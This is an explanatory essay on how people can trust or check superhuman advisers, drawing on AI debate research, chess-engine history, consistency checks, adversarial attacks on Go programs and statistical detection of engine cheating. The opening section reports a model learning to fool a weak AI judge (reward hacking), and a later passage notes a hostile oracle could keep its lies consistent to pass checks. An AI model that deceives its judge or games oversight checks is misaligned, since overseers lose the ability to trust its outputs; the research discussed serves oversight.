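Debate could also be used to train AIs, as Irving and colleagues intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

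An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but a further round of debate made up for this. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of the criticism. In early tests without a limit, the judge favoured long arguments, so the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

### When the judge is far below the debaters

A commenter on the second game argued that debate can't work when the gap in skill between the judge and the debaters is too large, because the judge can no longer follow the details of the position and has to rely on general principles, such as keeping the king safe or controlling the centre. Both sides can appeal to such principles, but the right move depends on the details. Willis reached much the same conclusion after seeing readers struggle. Detailed lines were too long for them to check, and the honest and deceptive AIs could probably argue from basic principles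 equally well.

Judges who can't check an argument may respond to how it sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). Tricks such as jargon, fallacies and extra length moved verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only tricks that worked on at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

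More persuasive AIs could make this worse. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones. But Khan and colleagues found that in debates this advantage grew with persuasiveness, perhaps because a debater has an opponent. With a single adviser, they found that greater persuasiveness favoured the wrong answer.

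The main reply to the commenter is that a debate can go beyond general principles and continue until the judge sees the result directly. The beginner's fatal capture, for example, could be refuted in one move, because White's queen stood next to Black's and could take it. The beginner only needed to look at White's next move, not weigh the advisers' strategic ideas. A rule requiring the honest adviser to show White's reply before the beginner moved might have saved the game.

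The losing move in Willis's second position is much harder to expose. Six moves of the refutation were not enough to convince a reader rated about 1450, so the debaters might have had to play on until checkmate, when even a beginner could see who won. That is possible in a written debate with no clock, but a player who has to choose a move in a few minutes doesn't have time for it.

Irving and colleagues propose solving the time problem by holding the debates during training and letting the finished AI answer alone. The person receiving the answer must then trust a single adviser and hope that the training worked. Debate during use keeps the second adviser, but it needs a question that the judge can eventually settle. A chess game always ends in a result that anyone can recognise, but two AIs debating whether a new drug will cause harm in twenty years cannot reach such a result by continuing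 to argue.

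## How strong players have used engines, and where engines were wrong

World-class players have both trusted and misjudged engines with titles at stake, and we can now use stronger engines to check their decisions. The best-known case is Kasparov's six-game match against Deep Blue in New York in May 1997. Deep Blue was his opponent, not his adviser, but he still had to decide how much to trust its moves.

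### Resigning a drawn game

Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue had White and outplayed him. It moved a rook to a6, reaching the position below, and Kasparov resigned.

```
8  .  r  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  k  p  .
6  R  q  Q  b  .  p  .  p
5  .  p  .  P  p  P  .  .
4  .  P  p  .  B  .  .  .
3  .  .  P  .  .  .  .  P
2  .  .  .  .  .  .  P  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  K  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
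```

White is attacking the black queen, and exchanging queens leaves Black in a hopeless position. But *Chess*, a newspaper column from that week (Hartston, 1997), explained that Black could have moved the queen to e3. White can then take the bishop on d6, but Black brings the rook to e8 and threatens to draw by checking the white king again and again, which is called perpetual check.

Chess fans on the internet soon found the draw. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day to tell him, and that he thought for five minutes before conceding he had missed it. Deep Blue had missed it too, because the checks went slightly beyond the depth of its search. During game 3, one of its programmers announced that they had since entered the queen move and let the machine run for several minutes, after which it evaluated the position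 as a draw.

Later analysis is a little less definite. In *Deep Blue*, a 2009 thread on a computer-chess forum, Fguy64 asked whether the machine could have been expected to see the draw. Another member, Dann Corbit, posted a ten-hour analysis by Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time. Rybka first chose to exchange queens, which it scored at more than two pawns in White's favour, but within seconds it switched to the move Kasparov missed. It never rated the position as equal, and its last evaluation still had White ahead by about 0.8 of a pawn. A third member pointed to a line that he thought gave White practical winning chances. Many analysts using engines have judged the position a draw, but their judgement is not a proof.

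Kasparov had good reason to play on without proof of a draw. Resigning scores 0, and playing on could not have scored less, so even a 5% chance of a draw was worth taking. He was in the nearly lost position from the earlier break-even table, where a player risks almost nothing by doubting the machine. He could have checked by playing the queen move and making Deep Blue find an answer. Schaeffer and Plaat think he resigned to avoid dragging out the humiliation, which does matter in a long match, but surely less than half a point.

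Kasparov also seems to have assumed that no draw was possible. Foo (2014) interviewed Mig Greengard, who had been Kasparov's aide for 14 years, for the radio feature *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Greengard said Kasparov might have tried the move against a person, in case his opponent had miscalculated, but he trusted the computer not to have left him a way out. It made no sense to him that a machine could "play like God" and then blunder in the same game.

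### The moves he thought no machine could find

Deep Blue had earned that respect about ten moves earlier. On move 36, it could have sent its queen to b6 to win pawns. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints 1997 notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, who wrote that going after the pawns would have given Black considerable counterplay, and that most programs of the time immediately went for them. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns, then put its bishop on e4, where it shut down Black's only chance of activity.

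Kasparov believed that only the world's top players could find the bishop move. After game 3, he suggested that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. Anicker considers this suspicion perfectly plausible for 1997, when engines calculated better than people but were weak at long-term planning.

The explanation in Deep Blue's log is more mundane. The machine rejected the queen move to b6 because it had searched further. The programmer Robert Hyatt posted the log entry for move 37 in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* The queen move had the highest score at first, with 53 and then 55. After about three minutes, a deeper search cut its score to 32, and the bishop move took the lead with 37. The log shows about 200 seconds of thinking, while Schaeffer and Plaat, who were at the match, put it at roughly 15 minutes, but the explanation is the same for either figure.

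Even a log has to be taken on trust when the party under suspicion supplies it. Readers commenting on *Deep Blue's cheating move*, an article by Albert Silver (2015), complained that IBM could have edited the printouts and that it dismantled the machine before anyone could test it again. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, replied in the comments that IBM had lost interest in chess.

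Testing the moves with other engines is a better check because it doesn't depend on IBM. Albert Silver reports that Komodo 8, Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6 all chose Deep Blue's move 36. Hyatt ran his own program, Crafty, on old hardware, and it switched from the queen move to the bishop move within half a minute. These results remove Kasparov's reason for thinking that somebody helped Deep Blue, though they can't prove that nobody did. In Komodo's analysis, the queen move on move 36 would also have kept a strong advantage if White had followed it with the bishop move, so the choice mattered less than it seemed to in 1997.

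### The faulty move in game 1

According to a popular story, Kasparov's exaggerated respect began with the game he won. On move 44 of game 1, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move that lost at once, which its programmers later blamed on a bug. Forum members in Hyatt's discussion quote *Behind Deep Blue* by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's builders. According to Hsu, the machine had chosen a rook check that would have prolonged the game, and the same bug had already made a smaller version of Deep Blue lose a pawn in a training game. A colleague fixed it that night.

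How Kasparov interpreted the move is disputed. According to Boyd, the statistician Nate Silver argued that Kasparov took such counterintuitive play for "a sign of superior intelligence". Murray Campbell, another of the machine's builders, told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. Campbell theorized that Kasparov then overestimated Deep Blue and so missed the draw in game 2, but said he did not know if this was true.

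Greengard relayed Kasparov's reply that the idea was ridiculous and the move had no effect on him. Hyatt calls the story idle speculation. In a statement a week after the match, which Schaeffer and Plaat quote, Kasparov called game 2 decisive, said it had left a scar in his memory, and admired the machine's "very human sense of danger". The evidence that Deep Blue's play in game 2 shook him is therefore much better than the evidence that the bug did.

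The mistake in the story is easy to make, whether or not Kasparov made it. Another forum member pointed out that Hyatt, an experienced chess programmer with 15 years of hindsight, had denied that there was a bug before he looked at Hsu's book. Hyatt had suggested that the random rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find, which would imply an extremely deep search. An observer can't tell from the move alone whether it has a reason too deep to follow or is random. Checking the move with a second engine would have been useful.

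### Kramnik's home preparation

In game 8 of his 2004 world title defence against Peter Leko in Brissago, Switzerland, Vladimir Kramnik followed a line that his team had prepared with advice from an engine. He gave up his queen for a rook and relied on a pawn that was two steps from becoming a new queen. Leko moved his queen to d3, next to the defences of Kramnik's king, and Kramnik had no good answer. He resigned seven moves later.

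Kramnik believed he was following checked analysis that won for White. By most accounts, the engine's early evaluation did favour White, but his team had not let it run long enough to find Leko's reply. They could easily have checked the line before the game by playing it forward to the position after the queen sacrifice and letting the engine search from there. Leko worked out the reply at the board, with his clock running. Kramnik kept his title only by winning the last game, which tied the match.

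A player's own doubts should have been useful here, since a line that gives up a queen deserves careful checking. But an engine's approval can make checking seem unnecessary, and a player with a prepared line has little reason to spend time on it at the board. An evaluation after one minute also looks the same as one after an hour, so the player can't tell from the number whether it is about to change.

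### How engines became the authority

Players in 2004 could still regard an engine as a very strong calculator with poor judgement. Anicker writes that for two decades after Deep Blue, machines were better overall but people could still add something. He says this period ended with AlphaZero in 2017 and the engines that learned from it. He quotes Vincent Keymer, a top-20 player, as saying that engines "cannot be corrected anymore by human players". A player may reject an engine's line because it doesn't suit their style or is too complicated, but can't improve on it objectively.

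Broadcasts of top tournaments also changed. At the 2013 world championship, the commentators worked without engines to give viewers a human view of the game, but anyone at home with a computer could refute them. From 2014, organisers compromised by adding a bar beside the board that shows the engine's estimate of which side is better and by how much, without showing the commentators its moves. The bar works much like the attention signals in the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, because commentators can see from a sudden swing that something has happened but have to work out what. Anicker finds that they usually start from the bar, and quickly take back an opinion when the bar contradicts it.

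The way players and commentators talk shows that they now treat the engine as the authority. When commentators praise a move that the engine does not rate highly, they tend to add that it is good "practically speaking", a phrase that appears 24 times in Anicker's transcripts. Chess sites rate games by "accuracy", which measures how closely a player's moves match the engine's choices. This is a sensible way to grade people, since the engine is nearly always right, but it can't reveal the engine's mistakes. A player who found a better move than the engine did would get a lower score. Anicker notes that players treat current engine evaluations as objective, although the evaluation of a position can change with each new generation of engines.

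Professionals now memorise long sequences of engine moves before a game, often without understanding them. A commentator at the 2024 world championship called the gap between preparation and understanding terrible, because "your assistant, the computer, is far, far too strong for you". Players often make mistakes soon after the opponent leaves the prepared line. Narayanan and colleagues measured the same difficulty in amateurs, and it evidently affects top players too.

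Memorised advice is most reliable in the positions its user expected, so opponents have good reason to avoid those positions. Some grandmasters deliberately play slightly inferior moves early on, so that the other player soon has to choose moves without memorised computer analysis. Anicker suggests that this explains why a recent study found elite players becoming less precise.

### What a person adds to an engine

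Soon after his defeat, Kasparov promoted what he called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult an engine. He played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but only drew the Advanced Chess match 3–3. He concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games can't establish much, but his explanation is reasonable, because a player who normally blunders less than his opponent loses that advantage when both can check their moves with an engine.

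From 2005, the website Playchess held "freestyle" tournaments open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one using three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with machines could matter more than chess strength. One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, especially one proposed after the result was known.

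Still, the amateurs were good at running several engines and deciding which to believe when the engines disagreed. A person advised by several oracles would need the same skill, and the amateurs apparently had it without being anywhere near as strong as the engines. But the skill depends on the engines disagreeing for informative reasons, so it would help much less if they made the same mistakes.

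Engines have since improved so much that even a champion may have nothing to add to their moves. Anicker quotes a former world championship challenger who said in 2024 that, ten years earlier, he would happily have played against a supercomputer using an ordinary laptop and his own knowledge. Now he was not sure that his help would make a supercomputer more useful.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, seems the best place to look for whether humans can still add anything to engine play. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, so every serious competitor uses them. In recent world championship finals, well over 90% of games have been draws.

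We would expect this if people added nothing, but also if they added a little, because chess is probably a draw with good play, and a slightly better move in a drawn position leaves it drawn. Suppose 95% of games are drawn and a skilled user wins 3% and loses 2%. The user's expected score is 0.505 per game. Distinguishing that from 0.500 at two standard errors would take about 2,000 games, but a final in which 17 players all meet once has only 136. Even if a player did score consistently better, the reason might be faster computers or more patience.

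The draws therefore show how well an engine, with enough time, protects its user from losing, but not what the user contributes, because no engine competes alone in these events. A fair test would match a person with an engine against the same engine running alone, with the same hardware and time. Organisers could start the games from unbalanced positions to reduce the number of draws.

Few researchers have studied this question directly. In their survey, Ciancarini and Pareschi found that only seven of 84 groups of studies evaluated whether people and machines complement each other, and none of the seven involved a language model. They also warn against treating all human-machine teams alike. In some teams, each member keeps a separate role, as when a player asks an engine for a move and then accepts or rejects it. In others, which they call "Centaurian", the person and the machine depend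 on each other so closely that it is hard to say who decided. The freestyle winners were probably closer to Centaurian teams, whereas people usually imagine an oracle and its advisee in separate roles.

### Catching contradictions

People who can't correct an engine's moves may still be able to catch it contradicting itself. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. In a consistency check, a person asks a system two questions whose answers must agree by the rules of the subject, and looks for a mismatch. The person does not need to know either answer.

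For example, we can take the position in which Kasparov resigned, swap the colours of all the pieces, flip the board from top to bottom, and let White move instead of Black. White's rook on a6 becomes a black rook on a3, and the black king on f7 becomes a white king on f2. The two positions look different but are the same problem, so the player to move must have the same expected score in both.

Suppose an engine gives that player 0.50 in the original position and 0.30 in the swapped one. The true value is the same in both and the scores differ by 0.20, so at least one score is wrong by 0.10 or more. We can detect this error without knowing whether Kasparov's position was drawn.

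Fluri and colleagues used several such rules to test engines, mainly Leela. If a player has only one legal move, for example, the position should have the same value before and after it. The value should also stay the same after the engine's own recommended move. In positions without pawns, rotating the board should not change the value. Leela was consistent most of the time, but in rare cases it gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. These cases matter more to a player taking the engine's advice than its good average does, because the player asks about one position at a time.

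The method also works on questions with no known answer. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse in some years, which is impossible for a record. An AI system for bail decisions released a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal history. A person can see that something is wrong in both cases without expertise in forecasting or law.

Failing a consistency check can give an advisee good reason to reject advice, but passing is much weaker evidence and is never sufficient reason to accept it. A program that gave every chess position a score of 0.50 would pass all these checks and be useless. More realistically, an engine whose search stopped just short of the perpetual check would probably evaluate Kasparov's position as lost for Black and the swapped position as lost for White. The two answers would agree because they contained the same mistake.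 A hostile oracle could also keep its lies consistent, particularly if it knew which checks to expect.

### A losing strategy against top Go programs

An opponent who searches for an engine's weaknesses can find errors that years of ordinary play do not reveal. Programs have been far stronger than people at the board game Go since about 2017. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs, at superhuman settings.

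The attacker did not play Go well. It learned by playing against KataGo repeatedly, and was rewarded for whatever beat that program. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a closed ring around a small group of stones, then slowly surround that ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it, although a moderately good human player would have seen the threat.

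The same strategy worked against other leading programs without further training, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play. Anyone following KataGo's advice in those games would have received confident recommendations until shortly before the position collapsed.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several defences for Go programs, including training the programs on their defeats. These defences often stopped known attacks, but new attackers trained against the improved programs found other ways to win.

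| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions that show the weakness | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| A program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the surrounded ring. The programs had apparently learned to recognise the examples they were shown without learning the general rule, which a human player can grasp from one diagram. In the third result, a different design did not remove the weakness, which is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to check one adviser against another.

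Consistency checks that rotate the board would probably have missed this, because a program that overlooks a doomed ring is likely to overlook it in every orientation. Comparing evaluations along a line of play is more likely to catch the error, since KataGo's estimate falls from near-certain victory to defeat within a few moves. But somebody first has to reach such a position, and ordinary play hardly ever led to one in the millions of games KataGo played against itself.

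## How statistics detect hidden engine help

Players in ordinary chess events are not allowed to consult an engine during a game, but a phone can run one strong enough to beat the world champion. A player who breaks the rule is secretly taking advice from an oracle, and often the only evidence is the moves. An investigator then has to decide whether a run of excellent moves came from an engine or from a person playing unusually well.

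FIDE, the International Chess Federation, relies on a method developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. The method estimates how often a player of a given strength would be expected to choose the same moves as an engine, and measures how far the player exceeded that rate.

### From evaluations to probabilities

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) describes the core of the method. For each position the player faced, an engine evaluates the legal moves and calculates how many pawns worse each one is than its first choice. Regan and Haworth shrink these gaps when one side is ahead, because people make bigger errors as a game becomes lopsided. They also skip the first eight moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and positions where one side leads by more than three pawns.

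The next step turns the gaps into probabilities for a player of a given skill, which two numbers describe. Sensitivity, *s*, reflects how well the player notices small differences between moves, and a lower value is better. Consistency, *c*, reflects how reliably the player avoids large mistakes, and a higher value is better. The formula is

yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where all the probabilities add up to 1

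Here p₀ is the probability of the engine's first choice. For a worse move, yᵢ is smaller, so the formula raises p₀ to a higher power, which gives that move a lower probability.

Suppose a player has only three legal moves, and the second and third are 0.10 and 0.50 pawns worse than the best. With the values of *s* and *c* that Regan and Haworth fitted to games from 2006 to 2009, the probabilities are:

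| Move | Gap in pawns | Player rated 2700 (s = 0.080, c = 0.513) | Player rated 1600 (s = 0.168, c = 0.436) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 68% | 60% |
| Second | 0.10 | 31% | 32% |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.7% | 8% |

The two players find the best move almost equally often, but the weaker one is about eleven times as likely to choose the worst. Counting how often a player's moves agree with the engine's therefore misses much of the difference in skill. The method also measures the size of the errors.

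The published formula uses only the player's skill and the gaps. Unlike Maia, which learned from the positions themselves, it can't distinguish an obvious recapture from a strange retreat if the gaps are the same.

Adding up p₀ over the positions gives the number of times the player is expected to match the engine. The formula predicted a match rate of 56.2% for players rated 2700, who actually matched 56.3% of the time, and 44.0% for players rated 1600, who matched 42.9% of the time. For ratings in between, the predictions were all slightly too high, which makes honest players look a little less suspicious than they should.

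The current version of the model, described in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024), adds a third skill parameter and runs three tests. The first counts how often the player's move matches the engine's first choice. The second also counts moves the engine rates equal to its first choice, which exist in 8% to 10% of positions. The third measures the average size of the player's errors. FIDE's rules combine the three results into a single score.

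### Why raw match rates mislead

How often a player's moves match the engine's depends heavily on the positions, because nearly everyone finds a move that is forced or obviously best. Investigating everyone above a fixed match rate, say 70%, would be simpler but would not account for this. If an elite player matches the engine in all the obvious positions and half of the others, the match rate is 60% when 20% of the positions are obvious and 70% when 40% are, with no change in the player's skill.

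Regan (2013), in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, compares how often Anatoly Karpov's and Mikhail Tal's moves matched an engine's at Montreal in 1979, long before engines could have helped them. The two shared first place, but Tal had the highest match rate in the tournament, 61.6%, and Karpov had the lowest, 49.9%. About half of the difference came from the positions they faced, since the model's predicted rates were 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov. The grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched 69.1% of the time at a Moscow tournament in 2012 and scored only 3.5 points out of 9.

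FIDE's procedure has two stages to allow for this. A quick screening compares each player's match rate and errors with the average for their rating, on a scale where 50 is normal and the standard deviation is 5. The full test, which takes hours of computing per game, then accounts for the particular positions the player faced. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) reports that the full test most often lowers the score because the player's positions were more forcing than usual. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s got a screening score of 75, five standard deviations above normal, while earning 4 points from 9 games.

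The screening also protects players from a common mistake by their accusers. An engine's top move often changes as it searches, and someone checking a suspect's games at home may count a match if the player's move was the top move at any point. The screening follows a fixed procedure that counts only the engine's final choice.

### A rating from the moves alone

Regan can also run the calculation in reverse. He finds the skill values that best fit a player's moves, then looks up the Elo rating at which players typically have those values. He calls the result an Intrinsic Performance Rating. It depends only on the quality of the player's moves, whereas an ordinary performance rating depends on results and so rises when opponents blunder.

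One tournament gives only a rough estimate of a player's rating. For Montreal, the method rates Tal at 2730, give or take 185 points, and Karpov at 2625, give or take 155. Their official ratings, 2615 and 2705, are within those margins but put Karpov ahead. Over 18 games, engine help would have to make a player enormously stronger to be detectable from this estimate alone.

### From matches to a z-score

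Suppose a player faces 200 positions and has a 0.55 chance of matching the engine in each. The expected number of matches is 200 × 0.55 = 110. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies by chance, is

√(200 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 7.0

If the player matches the engine 138 times, the z-score, or number of standard deviations above expectation, is

z = (138 − 110) / 7.04 ≈ 3.98

An honest player would score this high about once in 29,000 such performances.

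This calculation assumes that moves are independent, but consecutive moves often belong to one plan. Regan corrects for this by widening the standard deviation, using millions of trials on artificial players assembled from real games. The correction greatly changes the probability of extreme scores. If the true standard deviation were 10% larger, z would fall to 3.62, and the probability would rise from 1 in 29,000 to about 1 in 6,700.

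### What a flag means

In this example, 1 in 29,000 is the probability of the evidence if the player is innocent. The probability that the player is innocent given the evidence also depends on the base rate, or how common cheating is. Confusing the two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

Suppose 1 player in 10,000 cheats, and the test flags anyone who scores at least z = 4, as half of the cheats do. A million players would include 100 cheats, and the test would flag 50 of them. It would also flag about 32 of the 999,900 honest players, because 1 in 31,600 scores that high by chance. The probability that a flagged player cheated is therefore 50 out of 82, or about 61%.

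Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, puts the base rate at 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 for games played in person, and 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 online. These are rough estimates, but the difference between them changes the meaning of the same score completely:

| Share of players who cheat | Power 0.1 | Power 0.5 | Power 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 24% | 61% | 76% |
| 1 in 200 | 94% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
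| 1 in 50 | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The percentages are the probability that a player flagged at z = 4 cheated. If the scores follow the bell curve, as Regan intends, this probability depends on the test's power, which is the share of cheats it catches. The threshold alone fixes the share of honest players who are flagged, so when a test misses more cheats, its flags are less trustworthy. The effect is large for in-person games, where cheats are rare. Regan argues in his lecture on cognitive modelling that power doesn't affect the probability, because a test that catches fewer cheats will also flag fewer brilliant honest players, but that can't happen if the threshold fixes their share.

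The 61% is also an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Suppose cheats' scores follow a bell curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1. A cheat is then about 3,000 times as likely as an honest player to score exactly 4. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that a player cheated is only 23% for a score of exactly 4, but 94% for a score of exactly 5.

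### A hundred thousand honest performances

Regan estimates that a year's notable tournaments include about 100,000 performances, counting each player once per event. Even if every player were honest, chance alone would produce some very high scores.

| Threshold | Frequency in honest play | Expected false flags in 100,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 | almost certain |
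| 3.00 | 1 in 741 | 135 | almost certain |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,600 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 4.25 | 1 in 93,600 | 1.1 | 66% |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | 3% |

Testing more people doesn't change the share of flags that are false if the base rate stays the same, because true and false flags increase in proportion. With 10 cheats among 100,000 players, a threshold of 4 would flag five cheats and about three honest players, so cheats would again make up 61% of those flagged. But the number of innocent people under suspicion grows with every tournament tested. Anyone judging the highest score of the year also needs to know how many players were tested.

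Regan considers an open tournament of 500 players in which three score 3.54. He combines the three scores into one of 6.13 and concludes that, even after allowing for the number of players, it is astronomically unlikely that everyone was honest. But if the three players were noticed because of their scores, the relevant probability is that of at least three among 500 honest players scoring that high, which is about one in 6,500. A year with 100,000 performances is equivalent to 200 tournaments of that size, so chance would produce such a result in about one year in 32, which makes it suspicious but far from astronomically unlikely.

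### The thresholds FIDE uses

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set different thresholds for different situations and currently approve only Regan's method. A disciplinary panel cited these rules as still in force in July 2026.

| Situation | Threshold | Other evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 4.25 | No |
| In person | 5.00 | No |
| Either | 2.50 | Yes |

A score above the first or second threshold creates a presumption of cheating, and if FIDE brings a case, the player has to prove their innocence. After a game is over, it's hard to prove that you didn't look at an engine while playing. The in-person threshold is higher because cheating is rarer in person. If cheating has a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the test detects half of it, the odds that a player flagged at 5.00 cheated are about 174 to 1, a probability of 99.4%. FIDE aims for between 99% and 99.9%, which is how it interprets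 the "comfortable satisfaction" that the Court of Arbitration for Sport requires.

For online games, FIDE puts the odds at about 1,000 to 1. The formula gives roughly that figure if 1% of players cheat and the test catches all of them. If the test catches half of them, the odds are closer to 470 to 1, still within the range.

A score of 2.50 can only support other evidence. Honest players reach it once in 161 performances, so even if cheats always reached it, the score would raise the probability of cheating from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 63. To raise that probability to 99%, the other evidence would have to be about 6,000 times more likely if the player cheated than if they did not. A phone hidden in a toilet cubicle, with the game open in an engine, could easily meet that standard.

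But the other evidence doesn't have to be physical. The regulations' section on online cheating mentions video, situational factors and the opinions of grandmasters. An opinion that the moves look like a computer's is much weaker support than a phone, because the grandmaster is judging the same moves that produced the z-score. Treating the two as independent would count some of the evidence twice.

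### Nakamura's 46 games

In November 2023, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, won 45 of 46 blitz games on the website Chess.com and drew the other. Kramnik, the former world champion, publicly suggested that the result was too good to be honest. He calculated that Nakamura had performed like a player rated 3627, over 300 points above his rating on the site. Nakamura replied that Kramnik had picked a few dozen games out of thousands.

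Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, applied Bayes' rule. Nakamura's rating was 366 points above his opponents' average, which gave him an expected score of 0.8916 per game. They treated this as his chance of winning, so the probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games was

46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286

or about 1 in 35. For the base rate, they used a remark by another former champion, Viswanathan Anand, that about 1 online player in 10,000 cheats. They also assumed that a cheat would be certain to produce such a streak. The odds of innocence were then 10,000 × 0.0286 = 286 to 1, and the probability that Nakamura had not cheated was 99.6%.

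Assuming that a cheat always produces the streak overstates the evidence against Nakamura, because a real cheat might well lose a game or two on purpose. Using the expected score as the chance of winning helps him, because an expected score includes half a point for each draw and so makes the streak look more likely than it was. Using an average rating instead of each opponent's own also helps him, but only slightly. Maharaj and colleagues also treated the games as independent, although a frustrated opponent who keeps playing may keep losing, which would make long streaks more common.

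The base rate matters most. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), which proposes a test that uses the order of the moves, describes the 99.6% as robust across plausible base rates. Maharaj and colleagues themselves call the result very sensitive to the base rate, and they are right. It also depends on the probability of the streak, which Rosenthal (2025) put at 1 in 521 in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, after modelling draws and using the ratings in each game. The table shows the probability of innocence with each estimate:

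| Share of players who cheat | Streak probability 1 in 35 | Streak probability 1 in 521 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 95% |
| 1 in 500 | 93.5% | 49% |
| 1 in 50 | 58% | 9% |

A famous grandmaster with a career to lose is presumably less likely to cheat than the average online player, so the bottom row probably greatly overstates the chance of cheating. Still, the method can give anything from 9% to 99.6%, so it does little to settle the question.

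Nakamura's complaint about how Kramnik selected the 46 games deserves serious attention. Maharaj and colleagues dismissed it, arguing that evidence should count the same however it was collected. But that principle applies to all the evidence, and the 46 games were a small part of it. An accuser who searches a long record for its strangest stretch will always find something strange, so the test should be how likely an honest player with Nakamura's record would be to have a streak like this somewhere in it.

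Rosenthal answered it with data on 57,421 games, which Chess.com supplied when it asked him for an independent analysis. He simulated Nakamura's record 10,000 times, using the real ratings in every game. The disputed streak was only the eleventh least likely of Nakamura's career. The least likely was a run of 41 games in March 2020, with a probability of 1 in 6,943, and 45% of the simulations contained a streak at least that improbable. Kramnik objected to mixing games played at different speeds, so Rosenthal repeated the analysis with only three-minute games. The disputed streak ranked sixth among those, and 94.5% of the simulations had at least six streaks as improbable as that one.

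Even if Nakamura never cheated, he would therefore almost certainly have had such a streak at some point, so finding one should barely change how likely we think it is that he cheated.

Rosenthal's analysis takes the ratings as given, so it could not detect someone who used an engine in every game, because their rating would rise until their wins looked normal. Examining the moves is a better way to look for engine help. Regan (2023) did this in *Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?* and found z-scores between 0.6 and 1.7 for the 46 games, depending on the engine, all within the normal range. When he added six more games that Nakamura had played against the last opponent, two of which Nakamura lost, the scores fell to between −0.2 and 0.5. Nakamura had played only 50 to 75 points better than expected, while his opponents had played more than 200 points worse.

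Chess.com also found no cheating after producing nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games, according to *Chess Signatures of Play*. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), a disciplinary decision about Kramnik's public accusations, records that the experts FIDE consulted all considered Nakamura's streaks normal. The panel still declined to treat their report as proof that Kramnik's method was unreliable. Kramnik said that the method looked for "overperforming" streaks, not winning ones, and he had not disclosed it in full. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't refute the method, but they also have no reason to believe it.

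### What online platforms disclose

Chess.com also keeps much of its method private. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is upholding integrity in chess* (2022) quotes the company as saying that legal and practical considerations prevent it from revealing everything it measures. The company does say that its method centers on a statistical model of how likely a person would be to match an engine's top moves, which sounds much like Regan's. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* adds that the company runs simulations on millions of moves and games to study the limits of human play, and tries to catch as many cheats as possible while keeping false positives low. Chess.com does not appear to publish a threshold or an error rate.

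Online platforms also have information that tournament organisers usually lack. Regan's 2013 lecture mentions the exact time spent on each move and the profiles of particular engines. A player who takes five seconds over every move, easy or hard, might attract attention even if the moves are ordinary.

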